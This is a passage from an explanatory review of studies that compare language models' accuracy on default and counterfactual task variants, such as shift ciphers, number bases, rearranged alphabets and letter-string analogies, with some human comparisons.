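The gap per letter may be much smaller, because a message counts as correct only if every letter is right, so small error rates compound, as they do in long programs. In a 42-letter sentence, a solver with 91% accuracy per letter will get the whole sentence right about 2% of the time, and one with 99.5% accuracy per letter will do so about 81% of the time.

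But GPT-4's mistakes seem to replace whole words rather than scattered single letters. For one rot-2 message that decodes to "Well, if they don't come, so be it", it wrote "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". Half the words are right, and the rest are English words of about the same length. The model seems to have recovered part of the message and filled in the rest with plausible text.

Frequency in C4 alone doesn't explain GPT-4's results, because GPT-4 did better on rot-1 and rot-3 than on rot-13, which is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents. The number of steps could also explain the difference, since rot-1 and rot-3 need one and three steps per letter and rot-13 needs thirteen. GPT-4 scored above 3% on only three shifts, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

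The journal version replaces rot-2 with rot-12 as the rare cipher. Rot-12 is over 100 times rarer than rot-13 and needs one fewer step, so the pair is more closely matched in length, but the two ciphers still differ in direction. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 all decoded rot-13 significantly better than rot-12. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, which McCoy and colleagues interpret as a sign of a more general method.

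### Separating steps from frequency

Separating the effects of steps and frequency requires a model that gets some answers right at most shifts. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, achieved this by showing GPT-4 a worked example that decodes one letter per line, which raised its average accuracy across the shifts from near zero to 32%. They used single seven-letter words instead of sentences, in five groups ranging from ordinary words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

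The groups were meant to measure the effect of output probability, which is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text. McCoy and colleagues had already found a large effect. They replaced words in ordinary sentences with unlikely words of the same length, shuffled the result and encoded it in rot-13. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% to 13%. Both conditions used the same cipher and the same number of letters, so the number of steps was the same and only the familiarity of the answer changed.

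Prabhakar and colleagues counted the steps per letter in whichever direction was shorter. A shift of 25 takes 25 steps back but only one forward, so they took the count at shift $n$ to be $\min(n, 26-n)$. GPT-4's accuracy followed this count closely, falling as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovering towards 25. However, accuracy jumped at 13, even though that shift needs the most steps. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns.

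They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several factors together change the odds of a correct answer. If $p$ is the chance that GPT-4 decodes a word correctly, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 I + \beta_2 O + \beta_3 F + \beta_4 n + \beta_5 \min(n, 26-n),$$

where $I$ and $O$ are the log probabilities of the encoded word and of the answer, and $F$ is the frequency of the shift in C4. Every factor except $I$ had a significant effect, with $p$-values below $10^{-15}$. Steps, frequency and the probability of the answer therefore each help to predict GPT-4's success when the others are held fixed.

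The regression is less informative about how much each factor matters. Prabhakar and colleagues report no coefficient values. They had 12,500 answers (100 words in each of five groups at each of 25 shifts), and in a sample that large even a small effect can have a tiny $p$-value. They also point out that rot-1 and rot-3 are both common and short, so most of the evidence that frequency matters apart from length has to come from rot-13.

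When GPT-4 decoded shifts of 20 to 23, its letters clustered around two shifts, the correct one and the one it would get from counting the right number of places in the wrong direction. At a shift of 13 these two coincide, so counting in the wrong direction still gives the right letter. Some of the jump in performance at 13 could come from this symmetry rather than from practice.

Comparing the letters GPT-4 wrote in its working with its final answers gives better evidence for practice. Prabhakar and colleagues did this for rot-4 and rot-13, with 100 ordinary words and 100 nonsense words for each. Their counts add up as follows.

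| Out of 100 words | Rot-4, ordinary | Rot-13, ordinary | Rot-4, nonsense | Rot-13, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working entirely correct | 26 | 16 | 21 | 16 |
| Final answer correct | 53 | 70 | 8 | 26 |
| Final answer correct despite wrong working | 34 | 55 | 1 | 19 |

GPT-4's working was right more often for rot-4, as one would expect if fewer steps make a task easier, though samples of 100 make this only suggestive. Its final answers were right more often for rot-13. With ordinary words, a model can sometimes guess the answer from working that is nearly right. Nonsense words rule out such guesses, yet GPT-4 still recovered from wrong working 19 times with rot-13 and once with rot-4. Prabhakar and colleagues propose that it had a second, memorized route from the coded word straight to the answer, and that this route existed only for the common cipher. Harmless mistakes of direction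 don't explain these recoveries, because such mistakes leave the working correct. (Their text also states that final answers were generally less accurate than the working. In this table, that is true only of rot-4 with nonsense words.)

In their results, the step count fits GPT-4's errors well, but it may be partly a measure of familiarity. When they gave GPT-4 an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, it was nearly perfect at every shift, and subtracting 12 was no harder for it than subtracting 2. The difficulty of a long shift must then lie in finding a letter some distance away in the alphabet, and that difficulty may itself depend on practice. Text is full of letters in alphabetical order, so b follows a in a model's training data far more often than a is explicitly linked to m.

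Both difficulty and familiarity affect accuracy on shift ciphers, at least for models from 2023 and 2024. With plain prompts, a shift's frequency outweighs its difficulty so strongly that models are far less accurate on rot-2 than on rot-1 or rot-3. With worked examples, the number of steps also has a visible effect.

### Degrees of familiarity in other tasks

Wu and colleagues also compared altered conditions with each other, and some of these comparisons come close to the same design. The best-matched pair, which they discuss only briefly, is in the map task. One condition swapped north and south, and the other swapped east and west. Each change reverses a single axis, so both require the same work. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 placed all the objects correctly 71% of the time when north and south were swapped and 23% when east and west were swapped.

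Wu and colleagues suggest that some plotting software has an upside-down vertical axis, which would make swapping north and south more familiar than swapping east and west. They did not count how often this occurs, and Claude doesn't fit the pattern, scoring 50% with north and south swapped and 71% with east and west swapped. Because the task is symmetrical, both swaps take the same amount of work, so a difference in either direction must come from the model, but frequency is only a guess at the cause.

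GPT-4 adds more accurately in the more common bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though base 16 has by far the largest addition table. This resembles the rot-2 result. But the comparison of base 16 with base 9 is less well controlled, because filtering the test items left the base-9 sums with more carries.

Bases 8 and 9 make a better pair because their filtered sums are very similar in carries and length. Base 8 has nine fewer addition facts, but that difference is small compared with GPT-4's 59-point gap with a plain prompt.

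The results with worked examples in the prompt support this reading. One example raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%, and sixteen raised it to 99.9%, the same as in base 10. In base 9, sixteen examples raised accuracy to only 88.4%. GPT-4 evidently had a reliable method for base 8 that it could use after seeing a single example, and a less reliable one for base 9, though arithmetic in the two bases takes nearly the same work.

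Base 16 doesn't follow this pattern. It scored about the same as base 9 with sixteen examples (88.7% against 88.4%) and on three-digit sums without examples (33.2% against 32.2%), and it scored lower on four-digit sums. Its familiarity helped with the short sums in the main test but very little elsewhere, perhaps because its larger set of digits made the sums harder.

The guitar results are weaker than they first appear. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 fingered 25.8% of chords correctly in drop-D, a common retuning that lowers the thickest string from E to D. This was its best score on any altered tuning, but it scored 24.2% on a much rarer one that raises the next string from A to B. Each test had 120 chords, so the difference is two chords.

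The tuning that raises the thickest string from E to F is a fairer comparison. It changes the same string as drop-D by half as much, yet GPT-4 got only 15 chords right, against 31 in drop-D. Familiarity may explain this, but so may the direction of the change. Drop-D keeps every old note on the string, two frets higher, while raising the string to F puts the old open note out of reach, so a player has to rebuild some chords that used it.

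### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested it on the same five kinds of task, with rot-12 as the rare cipher. The gaps in accuracy almost disappeared. On acronyms, GPT-4 had scored 76% with first letters and 3% with second letters, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%.

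The task had not changed, so whatever made second letters so hard for GPT-4 did not make them hard for every solver. But two variants can still differ in difficulty when scores on both are near 100% or near zero. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. For sorting, they used lists in which every word begins with the letter i, so that a solver has to compare at least the second letters. o1 did substantially better at sorting these lists in alphabetical order than in reverse. For ciphers, they used messages with less probable answers. o1 did about equally well with rot-13 and rot-12 when the answers were ordinary sentences, but better with rot-13 when they were improbable. The probability of the answer alone still had a large effect on o1, whose accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% to 92%.

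They also compared how much o1 wrote before answering. OpenAI hides the model's chain of thought but reports its length in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. On the original tasks, o1 used far more tokens for the rare cipher than for rot-13, and far more for second-letter than for first-letter acronyms, although accuracy was nearly identical within each pair. For Pig Latin, linear functions and sorting, it used about the same number for both versions.

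Length of reasoning is a useful second measure because it can reveal a difference that accuracy no longer shows. But it measures the work the model did, which may be more than the task requires. Any solver that spells out each word may well have to write more for second-letter acronyms. The cipher result is harder to explain by the task's requirements, since rot-12 needs one step fewer per letter than rot-13. The symmetry of rot-13 might still save some tokens, because a solver never has to check which way to shift.

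These results are two years old, and several generations of models have followed o1-preview, so the results don't show how large any gap is in current systems. The tests also didn't cover number bases or chess. Yang and colleagues' scores for GPT-5 can't be used to measure a gap for bases either. For chess, Wu and colleagues used only one altered starting position. A graded test would need several that differ in how often they appear in text but not in how hard their openings are to judge.

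Many newer systems can write and run programs, which creates another problem for this design. A program shifts letters by two places as easily as by thirteen, and McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that a version of GPT-4 with this ability did much better on their tasks. If such a system shows no gap between common and rare variants, the program may have done the shifting, so researchers have to report whether the model could run code.

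## Training models without a familiar default

GPT-4 was presumably trained on far more decimal arithmetic than base-9 arithmetic, so we can't tell from its errors how hard base 9 would be for a solver equally familiar with both bases. A cleaner test would train one copy of an untrained network on base-9 sums and another copy on equally many base-10 sums, then test each on sums it hasn't seen. Neither copy would have a familiar default, so any difference in accuracy would have to come from the task or from the network's architecture, which may suit one base better than the other.

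This design measures how easily a network learns a method from examples, not how many steps the method takes once a solver knows it. A task can be much harder to learn in one base than in another even when the steps are the same.

### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both, so for 8 and 12 it is 4. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the greatest common divisor of pairs of numbers up to a million. Each model's training data contained numbers in only one base and no text. Accuracy was 84.7% in base 10 and 61.8% in base 11. About 61% of random pairs have no common divisor above 1, so a model that always answered 1 would have done almost as well as the base-11 model.

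The models had learned to use the last digits. In base 10, these show whether a number is divisible by 2, by 5 or by some of their products, and the base-10 model got exactly those divisors right. In base 11, a final zero shows only that the number is divisible by 11. By the same rule, a base-9 model would recognize only 1 and the powers of 3, as did Charton's base-3 model, which scored 68.9%. Models with no default base would then score about 16 points lower in base 9 than in base 10.

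Measured by the number of steps, finding a greatest common divisor is no harder in base 11 than in any other base. The textbook procedure, Euclid's algorithm, repeatedly divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder, and the number of divisions is the same in every base. But the base does change which shortcuts a learner can find. In base 31, where the shortcuts are as poor as in base 11, models of every size scored 61%, so a larger network didn't help.

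However, the gap nearly vanished when Charton changed the training examples. In the first experiments he drew the numbers evenly from 1 to a million, so 90% of them were above 100,000. He then drew them so that one-digit numbers came up as often as six-digit ones, and tested the models on the same kind of pairs as before. Accuracy rose to 97.6% in base 10 and 97.4% in base 11. Both bases had equal training in each experiment, but the gap fell from 23 points to 0.2. So equal training removes the advantage of familiarity, but it doesn't give a single figure for how much harder one base is.

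### Collatz sequences

A second line of work uses the Collatz sequence. If a number is even, the next term is half of it. If it is odd, the next term is found by tripling it, adding one and halving the result. Starting from 7, this gives 11, 17, 26 and 13. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained models to jump from one odd number to the odd number that follows the next run of halvings, such as from 7 to 13. They trained 56 models, one for each base from 2 to 57, each on about 300 million examples.

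The models for bases 8 and 16 got more than 99.5% right. Accuracy was 95% to 99% in base 10, 81% to 82% in base 9 and 37% in base 11. GPT-4 was also better at adding in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Since the same ordering appears in models that were not trained on any text, the ordering alone does not prove a frequency effect.

But the cause here is specific to the Collatz rule. To make the jump, a model has to work out how many times to triple and how many times to halve, which depends on how the number ends in binary. The last digit shows whether a number is even if the base is even, but in an odd base one has to add up all the digits. In over 90% of their errors, the models did the arithmetic correctly but chose the wrong number of repetitions. Addition doesn't involve this choice, so base 9 doesn't make it harder in the same way.

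Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, asked how many different training numbers a model needs before it gets 90% of new ones right. The task was a single step, either halving an even number or tripling an odd one and adding one. The results below are averages over two runs.

| Base | Divisible by 3 | Digits needed to write 200,000 | Training numbers needed |
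|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | yes | 7 | about 410 |
| 12 | yes | 5 | about 1,700 |
| 24 | yes | 4 | about 2,000 |
| 16 | no | 5 | about 5,500 |
| 8 | no | 6 | about 6,200 |
| 2 | no | 18 | about 7,300 |

Carries explain the split, and Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted it before training. Tripling a 5 in base 8 gives fifteen, which carries 1, but if a 1 arrives from the column to the right, the total is sixteen and the carry becomes 2. Each carry can therefore depend on the one before it, along the whole length of the number. This never happens when tripling in base 6 or any other base divisible by 3. Input length doesn't explain the results, since base 6 needs longer inputs than base 8 but far fewer examples. Which bases are easy depends on the operation. When the rule became five times the number plus one, bases divisible by 5 became the easy ones, and bases 6 and 12 became as hard as 8 and 16.

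When trained on enough numbers, the models reached full accuracy in every base. Researchers would have found a large gap between bases 6 and 8 if they had trained these models on 2,000 numbers, but no gap if they had used 64,000.

### Base 9 against base 10

The same measure can be worked out for addition. When a solver adds two digits in base $b$, the outgoing carry depends on the incoming one only if the digits sum to exactly $b-1$. This holds for $b$ of the $b^2$ possible pairs, or a share of $1/b$. The figure is 11.1% in base 9, 10.0% in base 10 and 9.1% in base 11. If carries govern how hard addition is to learn, a model without a default should need about as much practice in base 9 as in base 10. (The measure is better at separating zero from nonzero than at ranking the rest. For division by 3, it put the harder bases in the wrong order.)

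Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, came close to testing this directly. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to add numbers from 0 to 99, written in base 10 for one copy and base 9 for the other. After training on 70% of the sums, each copy got all the rest right. This is clear evidence that base-9 addition is easy to learn, but it isn't a clean comparison of the two bases. GPT-2 had already been trained on a great deal of text, and the perfect scores don't show which base took less practice. Hu and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 from scratch, which scored over 98%, but only on base 9. It would take little compute to train one from scratch on each base and compare how fast they learn.

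Their main experiment shows that equal accuracy in two bases doesn't establish a general method either. They held back a block of 441 neighboring sums, such as those near 50 + 50, rather than a random selection, and trained the models on the rest. The models failed in the middle of the block in both base 9 and base 10. They had relied on nearby examples in both bases, and only comparing accuracy between the bases would not have revealed this.

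Other experiments cover parts of the question. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to give any chosen digit of a number below 1,000 in any base from 2 to 30. Accuracy was 99.83% on combinations of number and base that the models hadn't seen. A solver that does its arithmetic in base 10 needs this conversion to put the answer back into the original base. If GPT-4 worked this way and made errors in the conversions, the likely reason is too little practice, since a far smaller network can learn the last conversion almost perfectly.

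A much larger base makes arithmetic harder to learn. In *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024), models needed less data in base 10 than in base 100 or base 1,000, whether they were pretrained or trained from scratch. Familiarity can't explain the result for models trained from scratch, but the size of the addition table might. The table for base 100 has 5,050 entries, about 90 times as many as the table for base 10.

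The base can also affect what a network learns internally. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes models trained on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16. The base-10 model learned to represent remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and the base-15 model learned to represent those for 3, 5 and 15, but the base-16 model developed no such representations. The paper proposes that this is because 16 is a power of a single prime, so it isn't the product of two smaller numbers with no common factor above 1. Nine is also a power of a single prime, so a base-9 model might represent numbers differently from a base-10 model even if it adds equally well.

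In *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025) kept the base fixed and changed the rule for carrying. Under one unusual but valid rule in base 3, counting goes 0, 2, 1 instead of 0, 1, 2, and the carried digit is 2 instead of 1. They trained a separate network on each possible rule in bases 3, 4 and 5, with the same amount of training for each. The networks learned rules with a simpler structure more easily. Ordinary carrying is the simplest, which Dawes and colleagues suggest may be why people use it.

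If people settle on the easiest version of a task and then write about it, the default will be both the most common version and the least demanding, which complicates any attempt to separate difficulty from familiarity. This doesn't affect comparisons between base 9 and base 10, where the carrying rule is the same, but it could matter for tasks whose default people chose for convenience.

### Word order and impossible languages

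The same issue arises for Wu and colleagues' task with reordered English sentences. Researchers can test whether an altered word order is harder in itself by training new models on altered languages from the start.

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini and colleagues similarly trained models on "impossible" languages, artificial languages with structures that no human language has, including English with its words shuffled by a fixed rule. The models learned ordinary English faster. If a shuffle is reversible, the shuffled text carries the same information as the original, so a perfect predictor would do equally well on both. The slower learning must then come from how the network learns, perhaps because neighboring words in ordinary English are better clues to each other.

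*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which builds partly on the same method, also reports that models learn natural and impossible languages differently. Critics dispute what such results mean. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that Kallini and colleagues' ranking of languages from less to more impossible is arbitrary, because nothing quantifies how far apart the languages are. Hunter objected in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues never compared impossible languages with artificial ones built on phrases, as human languages are. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the models struggled with impossible rules or with any departure from English structure.

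*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues from the finding that models learned some impossible languages. If people can't learn those languages, then what is easy for a network is a poor guide to what is easy for a person. The same argument applies to number bases.

None of this shows whether Wu and colleagues' word-order variants are harder than English. Japanese normally places the verb last, so a reordered English sentence can be unfamiliar without being impossible in the linguists' sense. We can't infer from results for shuffled text how a model trained on verb-final English would perform.

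### Extra practice for a trained model

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, but researchers can give it more practice in the variant and see whether the gap closes. Wu and colleagues did this on a small scale by placing worked examples in GPT-4's prompt. The gains leveled off as the number of examples approached sixteen, and they concluded that more examples alone were unlikely to close the gap. In bases 11 and 16, GPT-4 did worse with one example than with none, possibly because these bases use letters as digits.

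Sixteen examples are very little practice, though. Adding two two-digit numbers uses at most two entries of the addition table, so sixteen examples can show at most 32 of the 45 entries in base 9. GPT-4 had to supply the others itself, so its remaining shortfall in base 9 may still reflect a lack of practice.

Examples can also help without teaching the rule. In tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 got only 8.8% of three-digit sums in base 9 right without examples. They picked 14 sums on which ten worked examples had raised accuracy by more than 80 points, then removed different combinations of those examples. Examples that differed from the test question in only one digit of each number contributed far more to accuracy than random ones. GPT-3.5 seems to have been adapting a similar example, at least on these 14 sums, chosen because examples helped so much.

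GPT-3.5 did well at base-9 addition when the prompt contained a program for adding digit by digit and examples that followed it line by line. With ordinary worked examples, it had done far worse in base 9 than in base 10. In base 10, it did worse with the program prompt than when simply asked for the answer. GPT-3.5 could evidently carry out the steps of base-9 addition when the prompt supplied them.

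Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a particular task, provides much more practice. Hu and colleagues trained two Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on base-9 addition, one from scratch and one that had already learned from ordinary text. The model trained from scratch got only 30.2% of a held-out block of sums right, while the other showed no obvious drop in accuracy there. Its earlier training seems to have helped with the unfamiliar base, although that text may have included some base-9 sums. It still hadn't learned a rule that works at any length. Its accuracy was 91.9% on four-digit sums, which were longer than those it had practiced, and 51.5% on six-digit sums.

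The clearest result comes from Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*. They fine-tuned T5, a language model from Google, on 1,000 additions in each of four bases, using numbers as large as 15 decimal digits. They expected rare bases to be harder. Accuracy was 99.9% in bases 2 and 3, 99.3% in base 10 and 97.6% in base 19. (Models trained from scratch on the same 1,000 examples scored zero in every base, so they can't rank the bases.)

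T5 did slightly better in base 3 than in base 10, although base 3 hardly appears in text and needs about twice as many columns for the same numbers. The order of the results fits the size of the addition table better than it fits familiarity. The table has 3 entries in base 2, 6 in base 3, 55 in base 10 and 190 in base 19. Training on a thousand examples was enough to remove the advantage of the default base, and the small differences that remained seem to come from differences in the task.

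## People and models on analogies with a rearranged alphabet

Training new networks shows how hard a variant is for a network. To learn how hard it is for people, researchers have to give people both the default and the variant. The fullest comparison of this kind uses letter-string analogies, puzzles that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed for studying how people make analogies. If abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become? Most people answer ijkm, because they replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The default puzzles use the ordinary alphabet. The counterfactual variants give a new alphabetical order, and "next" means next in that order.

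The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu started the dispute in 2023 with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on analogy puzzles built from six kinds of change.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | abcd → abcde |
| Successor | abcd → abce |
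| Predecessor | bcde → acde |
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcd → abcd |
| Fix the sequence | abcwe → abcde |
| Sort | adcbe → abcde |

In the simplest puzzles, the second string differs from the first only in its letters. Harder puzzles add up to three "generalizations", such as making the second string longer, running it backwards, doubling each letter or using numbers. With doubled letters, for example, if abcd becomes abce, then iijjkkll becomes iijjkkmm. The students' scores varied a lot, but GPT-3 scored above their average on most types of problem. Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that GPT-3 could reason by analogy without any training on the task. Critics pointed out that several websites discuss such puzzles, so GPT-3 might have been trained on them. They changed the alphabet to test this.

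### A shuffled alphabet and a longer step

In *Response*, a critique first posted in 2023, Hodel and West (2024) shuffled the alphabet into the order xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse and printed it with each puzzle. They also doubled the step, so a letter moves two places instead of one. With both changes, if xylk becomes xylb, then tnjr becomes tnja.

Each of 121 students at the University of Washington received 18 puzzles: six in the ordinary alphabet, six with the longer step, and six with both the longer step and the shuffled alphabet. The students did about equally well on all three sets. With both changes in place, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of puzzle. It kept up with the students only on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, where the puzzle contains every letter of the answer.

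Hodel and West used the students' results to check that the altered puzzles were valid, not as a standard for GPT-3 to reach. In effect, they tested whether the altered puzzles were about as hard for people as the originals, something Wu and colleagues had not attempted. Webb had objected beforehand that people would also find the altered puzzles much harder, but these students didn't.

The students never saw the shuffled alphabet with the ordinary step, so their results don't isolate the effect of the alphabet. Hodel and West did give GPT-3 that combination, as a comprehension check. They concluded, by a generous standard, that it understood the new alphabet, because its accuracy was at least 30% of the ordinary level on every kind of puzzle except predecessor. Wu and colleagues' checks were much simpler than their tasks, but this check was the task itself with a shorter step, so a loss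 of up to 70% on it is part of what needs explaining.

### Moving two letters, or twenty

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the ordinary step but reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet. They also made up alphabets of 10 or 15 non-letter symbols. They recruited 263 people online and gave each of them 14 puzzles, drawn from ordinary, reordered and symbol alphabets. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to answer without writing out any working.

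On puzzles without added generalizations, people's accuracy stayed roughly level across all the alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most sharply with symbols. The table gives averages over all the alphabets, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Added generalizations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (73.4–77.3) | 48.8% (46.7–50.9) | 35.0% (33.0–37.0) | 45.2% (43.1–47.3) |
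| One | 35.8% (32.9–38.6) | 33.3% (31.3–35.3) | 17.5% (16.1–19.0) | 27.1% (25.3–28.8) |
| Two | 31.7% (27.7–35.8) | 19.4% (17.9–21.0) | 13.1% (11.7–14.4) | 21.9% (20.2–23.5) |
| Three | 26.0% (22.2–29.8) | 16.0% (14.5–17.4) | 7.8% (6.7–8.8) | 19.5% (17.9–21.0) |

These averages combine the default with the variants, so they show how well each solver did overall and not how far it fell. The mix of alphabets also differs between people and models. Among the simplest puzzles, symbols account for 14% of people's answers but only 2% of the models'. The models did worst on symbols, so an equal mix would widen people's lead. With one generalization, symbols make up 28% of people's answers and none of GPT-3's, which makes the near tie between them (35.8% and 33.3%) misleading. (The intervals for people are also somewhat too narrow, because they treat every answer as independent even though each person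 gave several.)

People's accuracy dropped substantially when a puzzle combined symbols with one generalization, so an unfamiliar alphabet seems to add difficulty for people too, but the simplest puzzles are too easy to reveal it. With three generalizations, people and models did poorly with every alphabet, including the ordinary one, and scores that low leave little room for a gap. The evidence that the variant is no harder for people therefore applies only to the simplest puzzles.

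The claim that GPT-3 matched or beat people depended partly on which people took the test. Lewis and Mitchell's recruits did better than the 57 students on the simplest puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, and they outscored all three GPT models even there. The recruits all had a perfect approval record on the recruiting site, and they knew they would lose their $7 fee if they failed the attention checks.

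People also saw a solved example before they began, and the models didn't. Lampinen had criticized this kind of unequal treatment in an earlier comparison. But Lewis and Mitchell tried a prompt based on the human instructions, with a solved example, and the models did worse with it than with the shorter prompt used in the main test.

In their comprehension checks, which were much simpler than the puzzles, the models had to name the letter after or before a given one in the new alphabet. GPT-4 always got the next letter right. It got the previous letter right 97% of the time when either letter had moved, and every time with symbols. GPT-3.5 scored only 75% on previous letters that had moved, and GPT-3 scored 82% on next letters, so part of their trouble with the puzzles may have been with the alphabet itself.

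A journal version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*, followed in February 2025. The new title limits the claim to GPT models, but the main findings in the abstract are the same.

### Wrong answers that follow another rule

Letter-string puzzles have no single correct answer. If abcd becomes abce, someone could reasonably decide the rule is "replace the last letter with e" and turn ijkl into ijke. Lewis and Mitchell counted this answer as wrong because they kept the 2023 study's scoring, which relied on its authors' intuitions about the best rule.

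They then sorted samples of wrong answers by hand. About 39% of people's errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Counting these answers as right, as a rough correction, raises people's average on the simplest puzzles from 75% to about 85% and GPT-4's from 45% to about 57%. People's lead shrinks only from 30 points to about 28, so the strict scoring does not explain it.

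The models also made errors that very few people made. They reversed the string, repeated it unchanged, or used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt. An answer that would be right in the ordinary alphabet is direct evidence that the familiar order interfered, whereas a drop in accuracy alone could have other causes. Lewis and Mitchell don't say how many errors were of this kind, and a count for each alphabet would be more informative than another accuracy score.

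### Number grids with a moved blank

Lewis and Mitchell also tested digit matrices, a task that Webb, Holyoak and Lu invented for their 2023 study. The solver fills in the missing cell of a three-by-three grid. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 _, the answer is 6. GPT-3 had outperformed people on this task, and de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) confirmed the reported effects with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model.

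The blank is always in the bottom right corner of the original grids. Lewis and Mitchell made two variants, one with the blank in a random cell and one with symbols in place of the digits. Each of the 301 people they recruited worked on only one version.

| Solver | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% (69.3–73.8) | 77.1% (74.5–79.7) | 70.4% (67.6–73.2) |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% (79.9–82.7) | 48.0% (45.5–50.6) | 79.0% (77.2–80.8) |
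| GPT-4 | 81.0% (79.6–82.4) | 47.7% (45.2–50.3) | 79.2% (77.4–81.0) |

When the blank moved, GPT-4's score fell by 33 points and people's rose by almost 6. In principle, moving the blank can only add work. In some grids, the third cell of each row combines the digits of the first two, so 1 and 3 give 1 3. The solver simply combines two cells to fill a blank at the end of a row, but has to work backwards to fill one at the start, and the row may not provide enough information. If the row is a blank, then 3, then 1 3, the missing cell could be either 1 or 1 3, so the solver has to check the column too. People did no worse when the blank moved, so extra difficulty is a poor explanation for GPT-4's fall.

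Memorized solutions are a poor explanation too. According to Webb, Holyoak and Lu, their digit matrices were new when they introduced them, so a model had little to recite. A more likely cause is that the default version puts the blank in the last cell, where the answer is whatever comes next in the text, which is what language models learn to predict. GPT-4 could still locate the blank correctly in all nine test positions (GPT-3.5 could in six). A model can therefore show a large gap on a task it never memorized, because the default version matches the form in which it learned to answer.

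Symbols made little difference to anyone, although they changed how the grid looked far more than moving the blank did. (The comparison leaves out grids in which the numbers go up or down, because symbols have no natural order, so the two sets of problems are not quite the same.)

A variant that researchers design to be as hard as the original task can turn out to be harder, as happened with story puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 and people which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third, then paraphrased the correct story so that its sentences no longer ran parallel to the third story's. GPT-4's correct answers fell from 31 out of 36 to 26, and people's fell from 564 out of 720 to 503. People's drop was smaller in percentage points (8 against 14) but statistically much clearer, so the paraphrase made the task harder, at least for a solver that had been using the parallel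 wording as a clue.

### Does a rearranged alphabet require counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell on the letter strings. They argued that a rearranged alphabet adds an auxiliary task demand. The solver, they wrote, has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet, which depends on counting, and language models are known to count badly. On this view, GPT-4 fails because it can't count along a list, not because it can't reason by analogy.

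The study used the same shuffled alphabet as Hodel and West. Ninety-nine people attempted six puzzles each with the ordinary step, and another 97 attempted six each with the longer step. Both people and GPT-4 did worse with the longer step. If step length had no effect, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one found in people would be 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

This result is hard to reconcile with Hodel and West's finding that students solved the longer-step puzzles about as well as ordinary ones. If both results held for the same people, those people would have to do better in the shuffled alphabet with the ordinary step than in the alphabet they learned as children. The difference probably lies in the participants and the instructions, which would mean that how hard people find the variant depends on how researchers prepare them. Hodel and West's students worked through 18 puzzles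 for course credit, and an example in their instructions introduced the new alphabet. Webb and colleagues' participants did six puzzles in at most ten minutes, for $3, and their only example used the ordinary alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell deny that the puzzles require counting. For example, if bfzt becomes bfzn in the shuffled alphabet, the solver must work out what pdic becomes. The solver can find t in the list, see that n comes next, then find c and read off the next letter, s. This gives the answer, pdis, without the solver needing to know that c is the 24th letter. With this procedure, the longer step only requires reading one letter further.

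When comprehension checks asked GPT-4 directly for a neighboring letter, it answered almost perfectly. If each lookup succeeds at least 97% of the time, two lookups should both succeed about 94% of the time, but GPT-4 averaged only 45% on the simplest puzzles. It could evidently find the next letter and still fail to use it in an analogy.

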